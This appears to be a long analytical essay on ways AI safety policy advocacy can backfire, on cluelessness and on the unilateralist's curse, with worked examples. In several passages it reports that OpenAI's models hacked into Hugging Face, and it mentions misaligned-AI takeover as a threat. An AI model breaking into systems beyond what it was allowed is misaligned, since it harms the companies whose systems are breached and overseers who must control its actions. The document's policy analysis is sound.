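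In the memos, attendees broadly agreed that AI safety lacks talent more than money. That fits badly with the advocacy charities' complaints and with the experience of one British lobbyist who wanted to move into AI safety. The lobbyist had worked in the profession for five or six years but had found only one or two suitable openings in the past six to twelve months. The field may have too few people who can start and run an organisation, and too few organisations that can pay ordinary advocates. If so, a donor who funds a new advocacy post could add more than an applicant who competes for an existing one.

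## Check the ways policy work could raise the risk

Some funders avoid advocacy because they fear it will raise the risk it was supposed to lower. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, as saying that most things that touch policy have "a high chance of being negative". He still considers AI safety a great cause. The list's author is about 60% confident that AI safety work has done more good than harm so far, but doesn't trust that number much.

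The AI researcher Richard Ngo uses "pessimization" to mean achieving the opposite of one's goal. In the form most relevant to policy, people who care about a goal create tools or arguments that others use against it. For example, a system that can push asteroids away from Earth can also push them towards it, and dangerous asteroids are so rare that misuse might be the bigger threat. Ngo also thinks movements sabotage themselves, partly because their members would lose status and purpose if the problem went away.

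*"Pessimization" is Just Ordinary Failure* replies that activists often lose because they choose hard problems with powerful opponents, and that one bad mistake can undo years of their work. It argues that Ngo compares activists with a movement that makes no mistakes, when he should compare them with whoever would have taken their place. Ngo agreed that people could use his concept to demoralise anyone who tries anything, and said it should count against the idea if he fails to describe the mechanisms more precisely. Eight mechanisms recur in arguments about AI policy, some with much better evidence than others.

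### Warnings that encourage people to build AI

Warning people that AI could become powerful enough to endanger everyone can give some of them a reason to build it first. A listener may remember mostly that AI could become very powerful, and either doubt the danger or think he would handle it better than his rivals.

This has probably happened. According to the list of harms, AI safety activity contributed to varying degrees to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Dickens also believes that talk about AI's importance encouraged people to build it, but he thinks advocates could have foreseen and avoided this by stressing that AI is risky. His advice is hard to follow completely, because AI can endanger humanity only if it is powerful, so an honest warning has to mention its power.

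It is less clear that the warnings did harm overall. Without them, the people interested in advanced AI might have been mostly optimists who barely noticed the risk, and they would probably have founded similar companies eventually, though nobody knows how much later.

Governments might react in the same way. Mikhail Samin wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence before alignment is solved, but in *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* he says he expects intelligence agencies to hear advocates' claims about AI's abilities ten times louder than their claims about its dangers. One advocacy group's web page claimed that criminals would probably use AI to hack almost everything and shut down the internet. Samin worried that the page would lead people to invest in AI for cyberattacks, and the group made some changes after he complained.

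The danger has probably shrunk since then. Governments can now see for themselves what AI does, and officials sometimes respond to an alarming ability by trying to control it. When Anthropic previewed Mythos, for example, the Trump administration considered requiring clearance before some releases. Advocates still need to be careful with officials who have hardly thought about AI. If officials leave briefings often asking how their country can get the technology and rarely how to restrain it, the briefings may be doing harm.

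### Rules that commit a country to the wrong approach

Dean Ball, who was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told 80,000 Hours that he fears "we'll lock ourselves in to some suboptimal dynamic" and bring about the future we wanted to avoid. He argues that nobody yet knows enough about what form the technology will take or how it will affect the economy. Legislators might guard against rogue AI when the real danger is a concentration of power, or use a computing threshold that soon stops identifying the dangerous models. Companies and officials would then organise their work around the rule, making the mistake harder to correct.

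In *The Timing of AI Regulation*, Ball called a bill on advanced models premature and proposed waiting for clearer evidence that such models could cause a catastrophe. He said he wouldn't necessarily be shocked if that evidence came soon. Once it did, he argued, legislators could target the most likely risks, and the federal government, which he thinks is better suited to the job than California, would probably act.

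The EU AI Act is the best real example of the problem. In *A Moving Target*, Leicht uses it to argue that wanting to regulate first is a treacherous basis for technology policy. The first draft missed general-purpose models, the most important kind of AI, but negotiators added rules for them before the Act passed. The example shows that early drafts easily go wrong and that legislators can correct them in time.

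80,000 Hours' article on government careers gives an example of laws that legislators didn't correct in time. Congress passed major opioid laws in 2016 and 2018 that dealt mainly with prescriptions, but deaths kept rising through 2022, partly because illegal fentanyl was driving the increase. A law that fails to keep up with a threat isn't necessarily harmful. The opioid laws would have backfired only if they had prevented a better response.

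How much this matters depends on how easily governments can fix their mistakes. 80,000 Hours thinks reversing a harmful policy is much harder than correcting a misguided think tank report, and Freitas-Groff's study of referendums supports this. Dickens is less worried because laws change all the time, and points out that the first environmental protections were weak and later laws strengthened them.

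Governments have already changed AI laws quickly, mostly by weakening or delaying them. Colorado replaced its law with a milder one after two years, and the EU delayed parts of its Act. If a rule costs companies money for no benefit, their lobbyists will try to remove it. Nobody has a comparable financial interest in fixing a rule that fails to cover a dangerous system, so that kind of mistake may last much longer.

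Waiting has not worked as well as Ball hoped, either. Almost five months after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, Congress still hadn't passed a comprehensive law. Ball could answer that the break-in injured nobody and so is weak evidence of a coming catastrophe. But legislators who wait for proof may still need years to agree on a text after they get it.

Others have proposed ways to keep rules from becoming outdated. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to regulate companies according to features such as their annual spending on AI research or computing power, so that a company that found a cheaper way to train dangerous models would still be covered. A Lawfare article raises the same concern as Ball about hasty rules and recommends having them expire after a set period. This would remove bad rules automatically, but also good ones if Congress were deadlocked when they expired.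 *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) compares SB 1047 with older regulations that failed or had unintended effects. It recommends technical expertise and adaptable rules, and does not conclude that governments should leave AI unregulated.

LawAI (2025), replying to an article that Ball co-wrote, argued that SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act already handled some of these problems well. Both bills were meant to apply only to companies spending more than $100 million on training runs, which exempts nearly every start-up. This threshold addresses the worry about burdening small companies better than the worry about missing the real danger. The best way to check for missed dangers is to see whether the existing definitions cover each model that shows a dangerous new ability.

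### Weak laws that prevent stronger ones

A weak law can raise the risk if people relax because of it, or if legislators who have just passed one see no need for another. 80,000 Hours warns people in government about giving the impression that someone is managing the risks when nobody is.

Samin's main argument concerns laws that advocates promote without mentioning extinction. Suppose advocates persuade legislators to act against AI-designed bioweapons and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to break its rules). OpenAI then spends $2 billion on preventing jailbreaks, and Anthropic sells a service that removes dangerous biology from training data. Both companies comply with the law and keep building more capable systems, until one of the systems kills everyone.

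To prevent this, the advocates would have to go back to the same legislators, admit that they had been worried about extinction all along, and persuade everyone involved to amend a law that seemed to be working. Samin thinks it would be easier to explain the real danger at the start.

One reader answered with rough odds. They assumed an 80% chance that AI will improve slowly enough for people to react to early accidents. In that case, modest rules would have a 50% chance of preventing disaster, and otherwise none. A drastic strategy would have a 5% chance either way. The modest strategy would then work 40% of the time (0.8 × 50%), eight times as often as the drastic one. With the other odds unchanged, the drastic strategy would be better only if the chance of slow improvement were below 10%. But the calculation leaves out Samin's concern that pursuing modest rules might make drastic ones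 harder to get.

Samin partly changed his mind after talking to people who work in policy. He accepted that it might be fine to raise other dangers to get a meeting and then discuss extinction as well, and he later said that the essay no longer fully represented his views. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* goes further, suggesting that worries about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance may be what gets extinction onto the agenda. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says that voters with such worries may still "believe in Skynet", the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films.

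Dickens briefly reviewed historical examples to see whether weak regulation leads to strong regulation. He at first thought that it did more often than not, but has since called the results inconclusive. A change in public attitudes could produce both the first law and the second, which weakens this kind of historical evidence. The most rigorous related study he found is a 1983 meta-analysis of the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a large one. Its results were mixed, and some showed the opposite effect. It also studied how individuals respond to requests, which may be weak evidence about legislatures.

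AI law offers some evidence for each side. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, and amending an existing law is usually easier than passing a new one. But Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have frozen state rules for three years in exchange for federal ones. If the federal rules had proved weak, states could not have passed stronger ones during the freeze, even if voters and legislators wanted them. Advocates therefore have more reason to worry about a weak federal law that overrides the states than about a weak state law.

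A weak law may also use up advocates' time, but the loss is small if they only publish a statement supporting a bill and no stronger bill is competing with it. The clearest sign of harm would be legislators citing an existing weak law as their reason for voting against a strong bill.

### Making AI safety one party's cause

Bills in Congress rarely become law without support from both parties. If AI safety came to look like a Democratic cause, some Republicans would oppose it simply because Democrats wanted it. 80,000 Hours warns that linking AI safety to one ideological camp makes it easier for the other to dismiss.

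The 2026 elections pushed in this direction, as Democrats in several states campaigned against big technology companies and the Trump administration attacked state AI laws. Segerie replies in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that AI policy is already partisan, so advocates have little reason to hold back. He seems too quick to dismiss Republican support. A Republican co-wrote the June draft, Florida's Republican governor objected to Trump's order on state laws, and members of both parties joined the new caucus in the House.

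Funders can also make the subject more partisan, for instance by giving mostly to groups on one side. One could track partisanship by counting each bill's co-sponsors by party, or by comparing Republican and Democratic answers to the same poll question over several years.

### What evidence on protests says about lobbying

Many people expect protests to turn the public against a cause, and researchers have tested this more carefully than the effects of lobbying. In *Do Protests Work?*, Dickens reviewed the best studies. He had donated to PauseAI US, which organises protests, and admits he would prefer to find that protests work.

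Ordinary comparisons can't show whether a protest won people over or took place where people already agreed. Dickens therefore concentrated on five natural experiments, most of which used rain. Organisers often cancel protests when it rains, so unexpected rain makes it almost random which places have one. Researchers compare later votes or opinions in wet and dry places. For example, rain on the first Earth Day in 1970 predicted weaker support for environmental spending years later, but rain on other days did not.

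| Protest | Estimated effect | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Tea Party, 2009 | Republican vote share up 1.55 points | Neighbouring counties have similar weather, so the evidence is a little weaker than it looks |
| Women's March, 2017 | Vote share of female candidates up 2.48 points | Rain did not predict attendance, so the researchers used a mix of weather measures |
| Earth Day, 1970 | Pro-environment opinion up 0.9 points | The effect on all adults was not statistically significant |
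| Black Lives Matter, 2020 | Democratic vote share up 2.7 points | Weather before the protests predicted the vote too |
| Violent civil rights protests, 1960s | Support among white voters down 5.56 points | It measured only violent protests in this way |

Dickens dropped the Black Lives Matter study because it failed its own check: the weather also seemed to affect the vote in six of nine periods outside the main protests. When he combined the first three studies, peaceful protests raised support by about 1.6 points. He then added three imaginary studies that found no effect, to allow for unpublished failures, which lowered the estimate to 0.8 points. He is 90% confident that protests work in certain contexts.

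From this he infers that calmer kinds of advocacy are also unlikely to backfire, though he says he has no direct evidence. The inference is reasonable for other attempts to influence the public, but weak for private lobbying. The experiments measured effects on voters, and Social Change Lab, in a separate review, had low confidence that protests change policymakers' beliefs. Lobbying can also do kinds of damage that a march can't, for example through a badly drafted clause or a quarrel with a committee chair. All five protest movements were also large, spread across the United States, and already widely supported, so a small group demanding a halt to AI development might get a worse reception.

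The studies provide even less evidence about partisanship. Where it rained on the day of the Tea Party protests, Republicans later won fewer votes but Democrats did not win more, so the protests seem to have brought out supporters more than they converted opponents. A movement could win votes this way and still become more partisan.

The Climate Emergency Fund's *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* (2026) cites a study that compared protest and lobbying more directly. American states with more climate protests had lower carbon emissions between 1990 and 2007, even after allowing for residents' ideology. The number of environmental lobbying organisations had no significant effect. The study was observational, so greener states may have attracted more protesters. Even if the results were causal, they would suggest that lobbying often achieves nothing, which is much less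 serious than backfiring.

### Advocates whom officials stop trusting

Officials may stop listening to an advocate who makes a technical mistake, predicts a disaster that doesn't come, or turns out to have hidden the real reason for a proposal. They may then distrust the next person who raises the subject. Samin thought any cybersecurity expert could have refuted the web page about hacking. He also imagined a newspaper story about "Luddites" secretly trying to infiltrate political elites, and argued that a strategy is bad if such a story would ruin it.

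One reader considered this fear unrealistic because politicians are used to people giving reasons that aren't their real ones. But Samin later became more concerned about careless meetings, after people in Washington told him that several specific problems he had worried about had happened. He didn't say which. He now advises against approaching policymakers without help from people who know policy and the law, and recommends bringing a draft bill to discuss.

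Concealment is common in AI policy. Segerie describes a joint statement to an international consultation by about ten organisations. Most of them had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI, but the statement named no risks, not even cyberattacks, because the organisations feared that officials would reject the whole document if they disagreed with one of the risks. Segerie's own organisation hesitated for two weeks, then refused to sign and submitted its own statement, which named the risks.

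Blunt advocates don't always alienate their audience. Segerie reports that one group invited officials to hear the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of doom at 99.999%, and that some were shaken afterwards. But this was one event described by a supporter, and officials who found Yampolskiy absurd may have been too polite to say so. The list of harms treats "crying wolf" as a minor problem because few AI safety people now predict disaster with such confidence. A forecast with a specific date is riskier because everyone can see when it fails.

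A 2022 dispute concerned the same problem of competence. Several AI safety writers proposed that 40–60% of alignment researchers should work on "buying time", which included persuading people in AI to slow down. They reasoned that a few exceptional researchers make most of the progress in alignment, so an average researcher may do more good by delaying dangerous AI, which gives those few more time, than by writing another average paper.

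Critics replied that many new people who understood neither the technical problem nor the politics could easily do harm. One thought that about half of the proposed activities were harmful if done badly, and that doing more of them now would probably be harmful. This critic liked the other half, but thought safety and governance teams inside AI companies were much better placed to do them. Another feared that a community organised around political action would stop reasoning carefully, though he considered buying time one of the best options for himself. Even the proposal's supporters accepted that both kinds of work could have negative effects. The dispute is a much stronger reason to be careful about who does outreach than to avoid outreach altogether.

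Dickens says he is mainly concerned because people he respects believe advocacy backfires by default, for reasons he doesn't understand. They may know of cases that nobody can publish without embarrassing an official. But outsiders can't tell how common such cases are, and people remember disastrous meetings better than dull ones. It would be useful evidence of backfiring if officials cancelled later meetings, or mentioned one group's mistake when turning away another.

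### Rules that slow only careful developers

A rule that slows careful developers more than careless ones can raise the risk even if it makes every regulated model safer. The usual example is China. American rules don't bind Chinese developers, who might therefore build dangerous AI first and with fewer precautions.

Whether a rule puts a rival in front depends on the size of the lead. Suppose an American company is nine months ahead of its closest Chinese rival and a testing rule delays it by two months (both figures are invented). It still finishes first, seven months ahead and with two more months of testing, but it has less time to spare if it later finds a serious problem. The Chinese company would move in front only if rules delayed the American company by more than nine months in total.

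*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) questions whether such leads last. If a rival can catch up soon, a country that gives up its safety rules gains only a temporary advantage, and its rival has the same reason to give up its own. The paper argues that this makes all of them more vulnerable. Critics can answer that even a lead of a few months would matter if the first superintelligence gave its owner a permanent advantage. Dickens thinks advocates can avoid the problem, and he takes it as a reason to prefer global cooperation to national or local rules.

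Export controls on chips should have the opposite effect, because they slow foreign developers but not American ones. One objection is that the controls give China more reason to build its own chip industry, which could make the race worse later. Dickens doubts this, on the general principle that making something harder doesn't make it easier.

No AI law has yet been strict enough to test the argument, since disclosure laws such as SB 53 take developers little time to comply with. Voluntary pledges may be a more immediate problem because the companies that take them seriously are the ones that already care about safety. A law at least binds careless competitors in the same country too.

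This mechanism is not among the main entries in the list of harms, partly because Anthropic has taken the lead and concern that China will overtake the United States has eased. That could change with the next few models. If the rule were doing harm, unregulated companies would gain on regulated ones faster than before, or developers would move their training runs to countries without the rule.

### Putting control of AI in too few hands

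Governments could make AI safer by licensing developers, restricting who may use the most powerful models, or taking over development themselves. Each would also give more power to an official or to the few companies that can afford to comply. The people in control might then use AI against everyone else and perhaps make their power permanent.

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that restricting access to models would leave the most powerful AI to groups rich enough to train it or unscrupulous enough to steal it. Such groups could become more powerful than any state. The essay recommends broad access instead, but that would also give the models to people who want to do harm.

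So far, this argument is mostly about what could happen. The closest real case is a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War over restrictions on how Anthropic's AI may be used. Ball's interview with Persuasion covered both this dispute and the danger of mass domestic surveillance. A government that controls AI for safety may still want to use it in ways that frighten its citizens.

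Some laws add much more to this danger than others. SB 53 requires companies to disclose information, so the public sees more, but the state gains little control over what companies build. A licensing office that could refuse permission in secret would be much more dangerous. Training costs already concentrate AI in a few companies, and a law limited to the largest developers does little to keep others out. The warning signs would be smaller companies closing because of compliance costs, or officials gaining powers that courts and legislators can't review.

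### A pause that ends in a sudden jump

A pause in training could make later progress more abrupt. Companies might keep buying chips to run their existing models, then use them all to train a much larger model when the pause ended. People would have less chance to learn from the systems in between.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the computing power used in the largest training run normally grows fourfold a year, but that during a two-year pause the hardware available for one run only doubles each year.

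| | Largest run without a pause | Largest run with a two-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| After 1 year | 4 | none allowed |
| After 2 years | 16 | 4 |
| After 3 years | 64 | 16 |

When the pause in this example ends, developers can go from 1 to 4 at once, a step that would otherwise have taken a year. This makes the first step after the pause more dangerous. The pause still delays their reaching 16, but only by a year.

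No government has stopped large training runs across the industry, so there is no real case to check. Companies might buy fewer chips during a pause if they couldn't train new models. An agreement could prevent much of the jump by limiting how quickly training runs may grow after the pause, or by covering hardware too, for example with the kits Kokotajlo wants for restricting a data centre to existing models. Chip orders during a pause would show how large the problem was becoming.

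Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* objects instead that supporters of a slowdown can't explain why it would lead to more care or wiser decisions. Lifland's comparison gives one answer, since researchers do far more safety work in his Plan A than in Plan D. But the objection is fair when a pause gives researchers no plan, money or computing power to use the time.

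A pause would also delay whatever good AI would do, and 80,000 Hours lists suppressing very beneficial technology among the harms of government work. Dickens accepts the delay, citing a fairly common view that AI poses 10 to 100 times as much existential risk as everything else combined, so losing AI's help against the other risks matters less than making AI safer.

### Which kinds of policy work are most exposed

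The table ranks the mechanisms by how strong the evidence is that they have happened or are likely to. The ranking is a judgement, and the evidence differs little between the middle rows.

| How the work could backfire | Evidence | Work most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings encourage people to build AI | Contributed to real companies, though others might have founded similar ones | public campaigns, briefings for security officials |
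| A law fixes the wrong approach | Laws tend to last, and early AI rules have missed important cases | drafting bills, writing technical definitions, government service |
| A weak law prevents a stronger one | Mixed history, but federal preemption could do it directly | lobbying for modest federal laws |
| The cause becomes partisan | Some movement in 2026, with allies left in both parties | election campaigns, partisan staff jobs, grantmaking |
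| Officials stop trusting advocates | Private reports with few details | private lobbying, especially by newcomers |
| Only careful developers slow down | No rule strict enough to test it | campaigns for voluntary pledges, strict national rules |
| Control becomes too concentrated | Mostly argument | work on licensing, national security jobs |
| A pause ends in a jump | No real case | campaigns for a pause |

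Policy researchers are less likely than lobbyists and officials to cause harm by accident, because other people can find the mistakes in a report before its recommendations become law. 80,000 Hours thinks government jobs carry a higher risk of accidental harm than most other work on AI governance. Research can still cause harm if legislators copy its definitions without checking them.

Ranking the rows by the size of the possible harm would change their order. A lobbyist who loses one official's trust may set a bill back by a year, but a licensing system that helped someone seize power could do permanent damage. Someone choosing between two policy jobs should therefore give some weight to the lower rows, even though the evidence for them is poor.

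## Decide how to act when help and harm are hard to tell apart

Some people who work on AI safety full time doubt that anyone can know whether their work helps. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* opens with a quotation from Holden Karnofsky, who thinks the odds that such work helps are "worse than 51/49", meaning even closer to 50/50. He said this to Rob Wiblin in July 2025, after joining Anthropic, in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

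Karnofsky was talking about effects on the whole future of humanity, over billions of years. Wiblin suggested that 60/40 was fairer for judging whether the work will look worthwhile in 20 to 50 years, and Karnofsky broadly agreed that smaller aims justify more confidence. Wiblin also thought that most of the work would make no difference either way, so the odds apply only to the part that does. Karnofsky's warning that most things touching policy have a high chance of being negative is also milder in context, because by "high" he meant approaching 50%.

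### When a near-even chance is good enough

Suppose a project would cut the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points if it helped, and raise it by the same amount if it backfired (both figures are invented). With a 51% chance of helping, the expected cut is:

(0.51 × 0.01) − (0.49 × 0.01) = 0.0002 percentage points

That is a fiftieth of what the project would achieve if it were certain to help. But with eight billion people alive, it is still worth about 16,000 lives in expectation, so a person could reasonably spend a career on it.

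However high the stakes, a project can be a bad bet if its possible harm is larger than its possible benefit. If backfiring would raise the risk by 0.011 points instead of 0.01, the project would on average increase the risk by about 0.0003 points, and higher stakes would make that worse. The more harm a project might do, the more likely it must be to succeed to be worth doing. The original project is also a poor choice if a safer one is certain to cut the risk by 0.001 points, because the safer one would do five times as much good on average.

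Nobody can reliably tell a 51% chance that a project will help rather than harm from a 49% chance. If the possible benefit and harm are equally large, a project with a 49% chance of helping is harmful on average. Karnofsky thinks people always tend to overestimate how reliably good their actions are. Someone who estimates a 51% chance and then allows for this tendency may have no reason left to go ahead.

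Wiblin objected that doubling all the work on AI safety would surely be better than a 51/49 bet. Karnofsky agreed, because random errors partly cancel in a large group. If 1,000 independent projects each had a 51% chance of doing one unit of good and a 49% chance of doing one unit of harm, together they would have about a 73% chance of doing good overall. With 10,000 projects, the chance would be about 98%. This should reassure a donor who funds many unrelated projects, but it is less reassuring about a field whose members share a mistaken belief, because their projects would tend to fail together.

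### Two kinds of cluelessness

Philosophers use the word "cluelessness" for the worry that we can't tell which of our actions will turn out best. Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* distinguishes a simple kind from a complex one.

Helping an old woman across the road is a case of simple cluelessness. It delays her, you and many other people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom and which children they conceive. One of those children's descendants might become a dictator. Such effects don't fade with time, and they probably won't cancel out in reality. If an action had 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of good, the total would be about 80 units from zero on average.

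Helping the woman could lead to a dictator, but walking past her could just as plausibly do so. These effects cancel in expectation, so you can ignore them when deciding whether to help her.

This reasoning uses the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities when you have no more reason to believe one than another. The principle leads to contradictions if applied carelessly. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf you have never seen. Dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red" gives a 50% chance that the book is red, while dividing them into ten colours gives 10%. Greaves thinks a restricted version still works when the two stories are exactly symmetrical. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

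In complex cases, we have specific reasons to expect one option to have better long-run effects, specific reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves gives the example of charities that hand out bed nets against malaria. The nets save children's lives, which probably also changes the size of the population. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so nothing justifies treating them as equally strong.

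AI policy is mostly like the bed nets, and Greaves lists large government decisions among her examples of complex cases. Wiblin described a typical conflict. Someone who fears misaligned AI usually wants fewer AI projects under tighter control, while someone who fears that people will use AI to seize power usually wants AI spread widely. Karnofsky thinks that almost anything that affects policy pushes towards tighter control or wider spread.

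Technical researchers have the same problem. 80,000 Hours' interview describes several ways even alignment research could do harm, such as by drawing people away from an approach that would have worked. Research results also influence which policies officials consider. Cluelessness is therefore a weak reason to choose research over policy, although policy work may have larger and more lasting effects when it goes wrong.

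### How to respond to cluelessness

The most conventional response is to make a best guess and act on it. Someone who has weighed the arguments about a licensing law might give it a 55% chance of helping and support it. On this view, complex cases are just harder cases of ordinary uncertainty. *The Learning Trap* uses simulated agents to examine a practical defence of this approach, that people who act on best guesses do better than people who refuse to compare the options. But whoever builds a simulation has to decide how good each option really is, which an advocate doesn't know.

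Others think a single figure would be false precision, and use a range of probabilities instead. Suppose the evidence supports any figure from 40% to 60% for the chance that the licensing law helps, and the possible harm equals the possible benefit. At 60% the law is worth supporting, and at 40% it isn't. Greaves considers three rules for such cases:

- A permissive rule allows any option unless some alternative is better at every probability in the range. Supporting the law and doing nothing are then both allowed.
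- A strict rule forbids an option if some alternative is better at any probability in the range. Both are then forbidden, which is no help to someone who has to do one or the other.
- Under the remaining rule, there is no definite answer about whether either is allowed.

She finds the last one the most promising account of why these decisions feel so uncomfortable, but it doesn't make them easier. DiGiovanni (2026), in an essay also called *Cluelessness*, argues more radically that people know too little about the possible long-run consequences of their actions to compare them, so concern for everyone's good gives no guidance.

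One reply to such arguments is to ask for a clear case in which people were confident an action was good, then learned of a new consideration that made them confident it was bad. *What's the clearest example of a complex cluelessness sign flip* expresses doubt that early warnings about AI qualify, because most of the people who gave them probably already thought that doing so might cause harm. If clear cases are rare, confident judgements may be more reliable than the theory suggests, though few judgements about AI policy are confident to begin with.

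Someone can also care mainly about nearer effects. Karnofsky suggests farm animal welfare or global poverty for those who want a smaller but more dependable impact. A person worried about AI may not need to leave the field, since a takeover in the next 20 years would kill or disempower people alive now. Focusing on those people removes the uncertainty about the next billion years, but it doesn't settle whether a licensing law makes a takeover more likely.

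Greaves also points out that people face complex cluelessness when they choose a degree or decide whether to have children, and most still manage to act. AI policy advocates seem able to do the same. They have to rely on judgement, but they can prefer projects whose value depends less on arguments nobody knows how to weigh.

### The unilateralist's curse

When any one group can act alone, it is not enough for each group to use good judgement separately. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, so the most optimistic member has in effect decided for everyone.

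Suppose ten policy groups consider a harmful project, and each has a 10% chance of misjudging it as good. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore:

1 − 0.9^10 = about 65%

| Groups able to act alone | Chance that at least one goes ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
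| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

None of the groups has to be selfish or biased in favour of acting. In practice their errors are probably related, since people in AI policy read the same essays and apply to the same funders, which would make the true figure lower than 65%.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the groups share their information and reasoning before anyone acts, although they may not know about one another and may still disagree afterwards. They also suggest that each group allow for the likelihood that whoever is keenest has overestimated the benefits. In one version of their model, a group that is the only one able to act should go ahead whenever it estimates the project's value to be above zero. If four groups could act, each should go ahead only if its estimate exceeds zero by at least one standard deviation of its usual error.

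The groups can also leave the decision to an existing institution or a majority vote. If at least six of the ten groups in the example had to approve, the harmful project would go ahead in about one in 7,000 cases. When a vote is impractical, a group can try to predict how the others would vote and act accordingly.

The opposite failure occurs when every group has a veto. If each of ten groups has a 10% chance of misjudging a good project as harmful, and any one of them can stop it, the project has a 65% chance of being blocked. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the UN Security Council, where any of five countries can veto a resolution. Joint statements by advocacy groups have a similar weakness if every signatory must accept every sentence, and so does a field in which most groups depend on one large funder.

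Deferring to the majority would also have stopped some people whom many now admire. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. In the original paper, Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is not clear more conformity would have improved history, a point that *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* stresses. But they also argue that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that a vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have wanted the leak. They accept that more conformity would do harm where people are already too reluctant to act alone.

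Some funders already avoid AI policy advocacy because they fear it will backfire, so telling advocates to defer to their most cautious colleagues could easily block more good projects than bad ones. A group can usually consult several other groups without giving any of them a veto.

### Questions to ask before starting a policy project

80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* calls AI policy and strategy possibly the riskiest area it recommends. People dispute whether the problem is real, success is hard to measure, and much of the work involves groups with conflicting interests. For people entering government, 80,000 Hours recommends three rules:

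1. Ideally, rule out anything that might have a big negative impact.
2. Develop expertise, get training, build a network and learn from the field's experience.
3. Match your capabilities to the project and to the influence you have.

Applied strictly, the first rule would exclude most ambitious policy work, which is presumably why it begins with "ideally". The others are easier to follow. Ignaz Semmelweis had the expertise but lacked allies. He discovered in 1847 that doctors could save patients by washing their hands, but he handled his colleagues so badly that his hospital abandoned the practice. 80,000 Hours thinks thousands of patients died as a result.

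The rules don't show which projects are too dangerous, but four questions can help. The first is whether anyone could reverse the project if it went wrong. A repeal clause is not enough if the project creates an agency, contractors and data centres whose owners would fight to keep them. Karnofsky disagrees with advocates who say they only want to give the government an option it can decline. He argues that this isn't neutral, because nobody knows who will be in power when the government uses it.

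It also matters who else has considered the project and declined. Suppose you think it is good and two other groups think it is harmful. If each of you is right 90% of the time, your errors are independent, and the project was equally likely to be good or harmful at the start, the chance that it is harmful is 90%. Your opinion and one of theirs cancel out, leaving one judgment of harm that is right 90% of the time. But this applies only to groups that declined because they expected harm. Others may have lacked money or staff, or stayed away because another group had announced work on the problem.

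You can then ask what the project would do if your main belief about AI were wrong. Someone who expects takeover by misaligned AI could imagine that the real danger is a human dictator, and someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 could imagine that it arrives in 2050. A project that would merely become useless may still be a good bet, but one that would become harmful depends heavily on a belief that many informed people reject.

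Finally, it helps to write down, before you start, what early sign would make you stop. It also helps to ask someone outside the organisation to watch for that sign, since the staff will be tempted to explain it away. Popularity is a poor guide to whether a project is working. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* (2026), which Luc Brinkman co-wrote, describes "hidden failure", in which a project has users, funding and admiring colleagues but achieves nothing or does harm. A policy project can fail in this way even if its bill passes.

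### Two projects compared

Consider a group that wants to brief legislators on incident reporting, so that companies have to tell the government when an AI system breaks into another company's computers. The group can correct a mistaken briefing the following week. A badly drafted law would be harder to fix, but widening the definition of an incident doesn't require dismantling anything. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois have already passed reporting duties, so the group would not be acting on a judgement that everyone else rejects. (It may also add less for the same reason.)

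The project is useful under several views of AI. Reports of break-ins help whether the culprit is a misaligned model or a criminal using an obedient one, and whether dangerous systems arrive in two years or twenty. They would do less to expose an official using AI to seize power, especially if only his own department received them. The group should stop and reconsider if legislators cite the reports as proof that someone is managing the risk, or if the new definition still doesn't cover incidents like the attack on Hugging Face.

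This project does well on all four questions if the briefer is competent. A newcomer could follow 80,000 Hours' rules by first working with people who know the committee and asking a security engineer to check the definition.

A campaign for a national AI programme is much riskier. Suppose the campaign asks the government to bring the leading companies into one project to build the most advanced systems. Supporters could argue that this would end the race between American companies, make their models harder to steal, and leave officials with one developer to supervise instead of five. Karnofsky thinks a country with a clear lead might also find it easier to negotiate a slowdown than one level with its rival.

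But a future government could use the programme to seize power at home or to dominate other countries. Wiblin fears that trying to win total victory over China would make a preemptive war more likely. Karnofsky wants the United States to keep its lead but opposes using that lead to take over the world. He suggests that countries might more easily agree to preserve roughly the present balance of power.

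Reversing the programme would be very difficult once the government had merged the companies and classified their research. The programme could also do more harm than good if the campaigners were wrong about which danger is greater, or about who would win the next election. It would be a good warning sign if sponsors removed independent inspectors from the bill, or if China announced its own programme in response, but by then the campaigners might have no power to stop what they had started. They would have a strong reason to hold back if other groups had declined to join because they feared a concentration of power.

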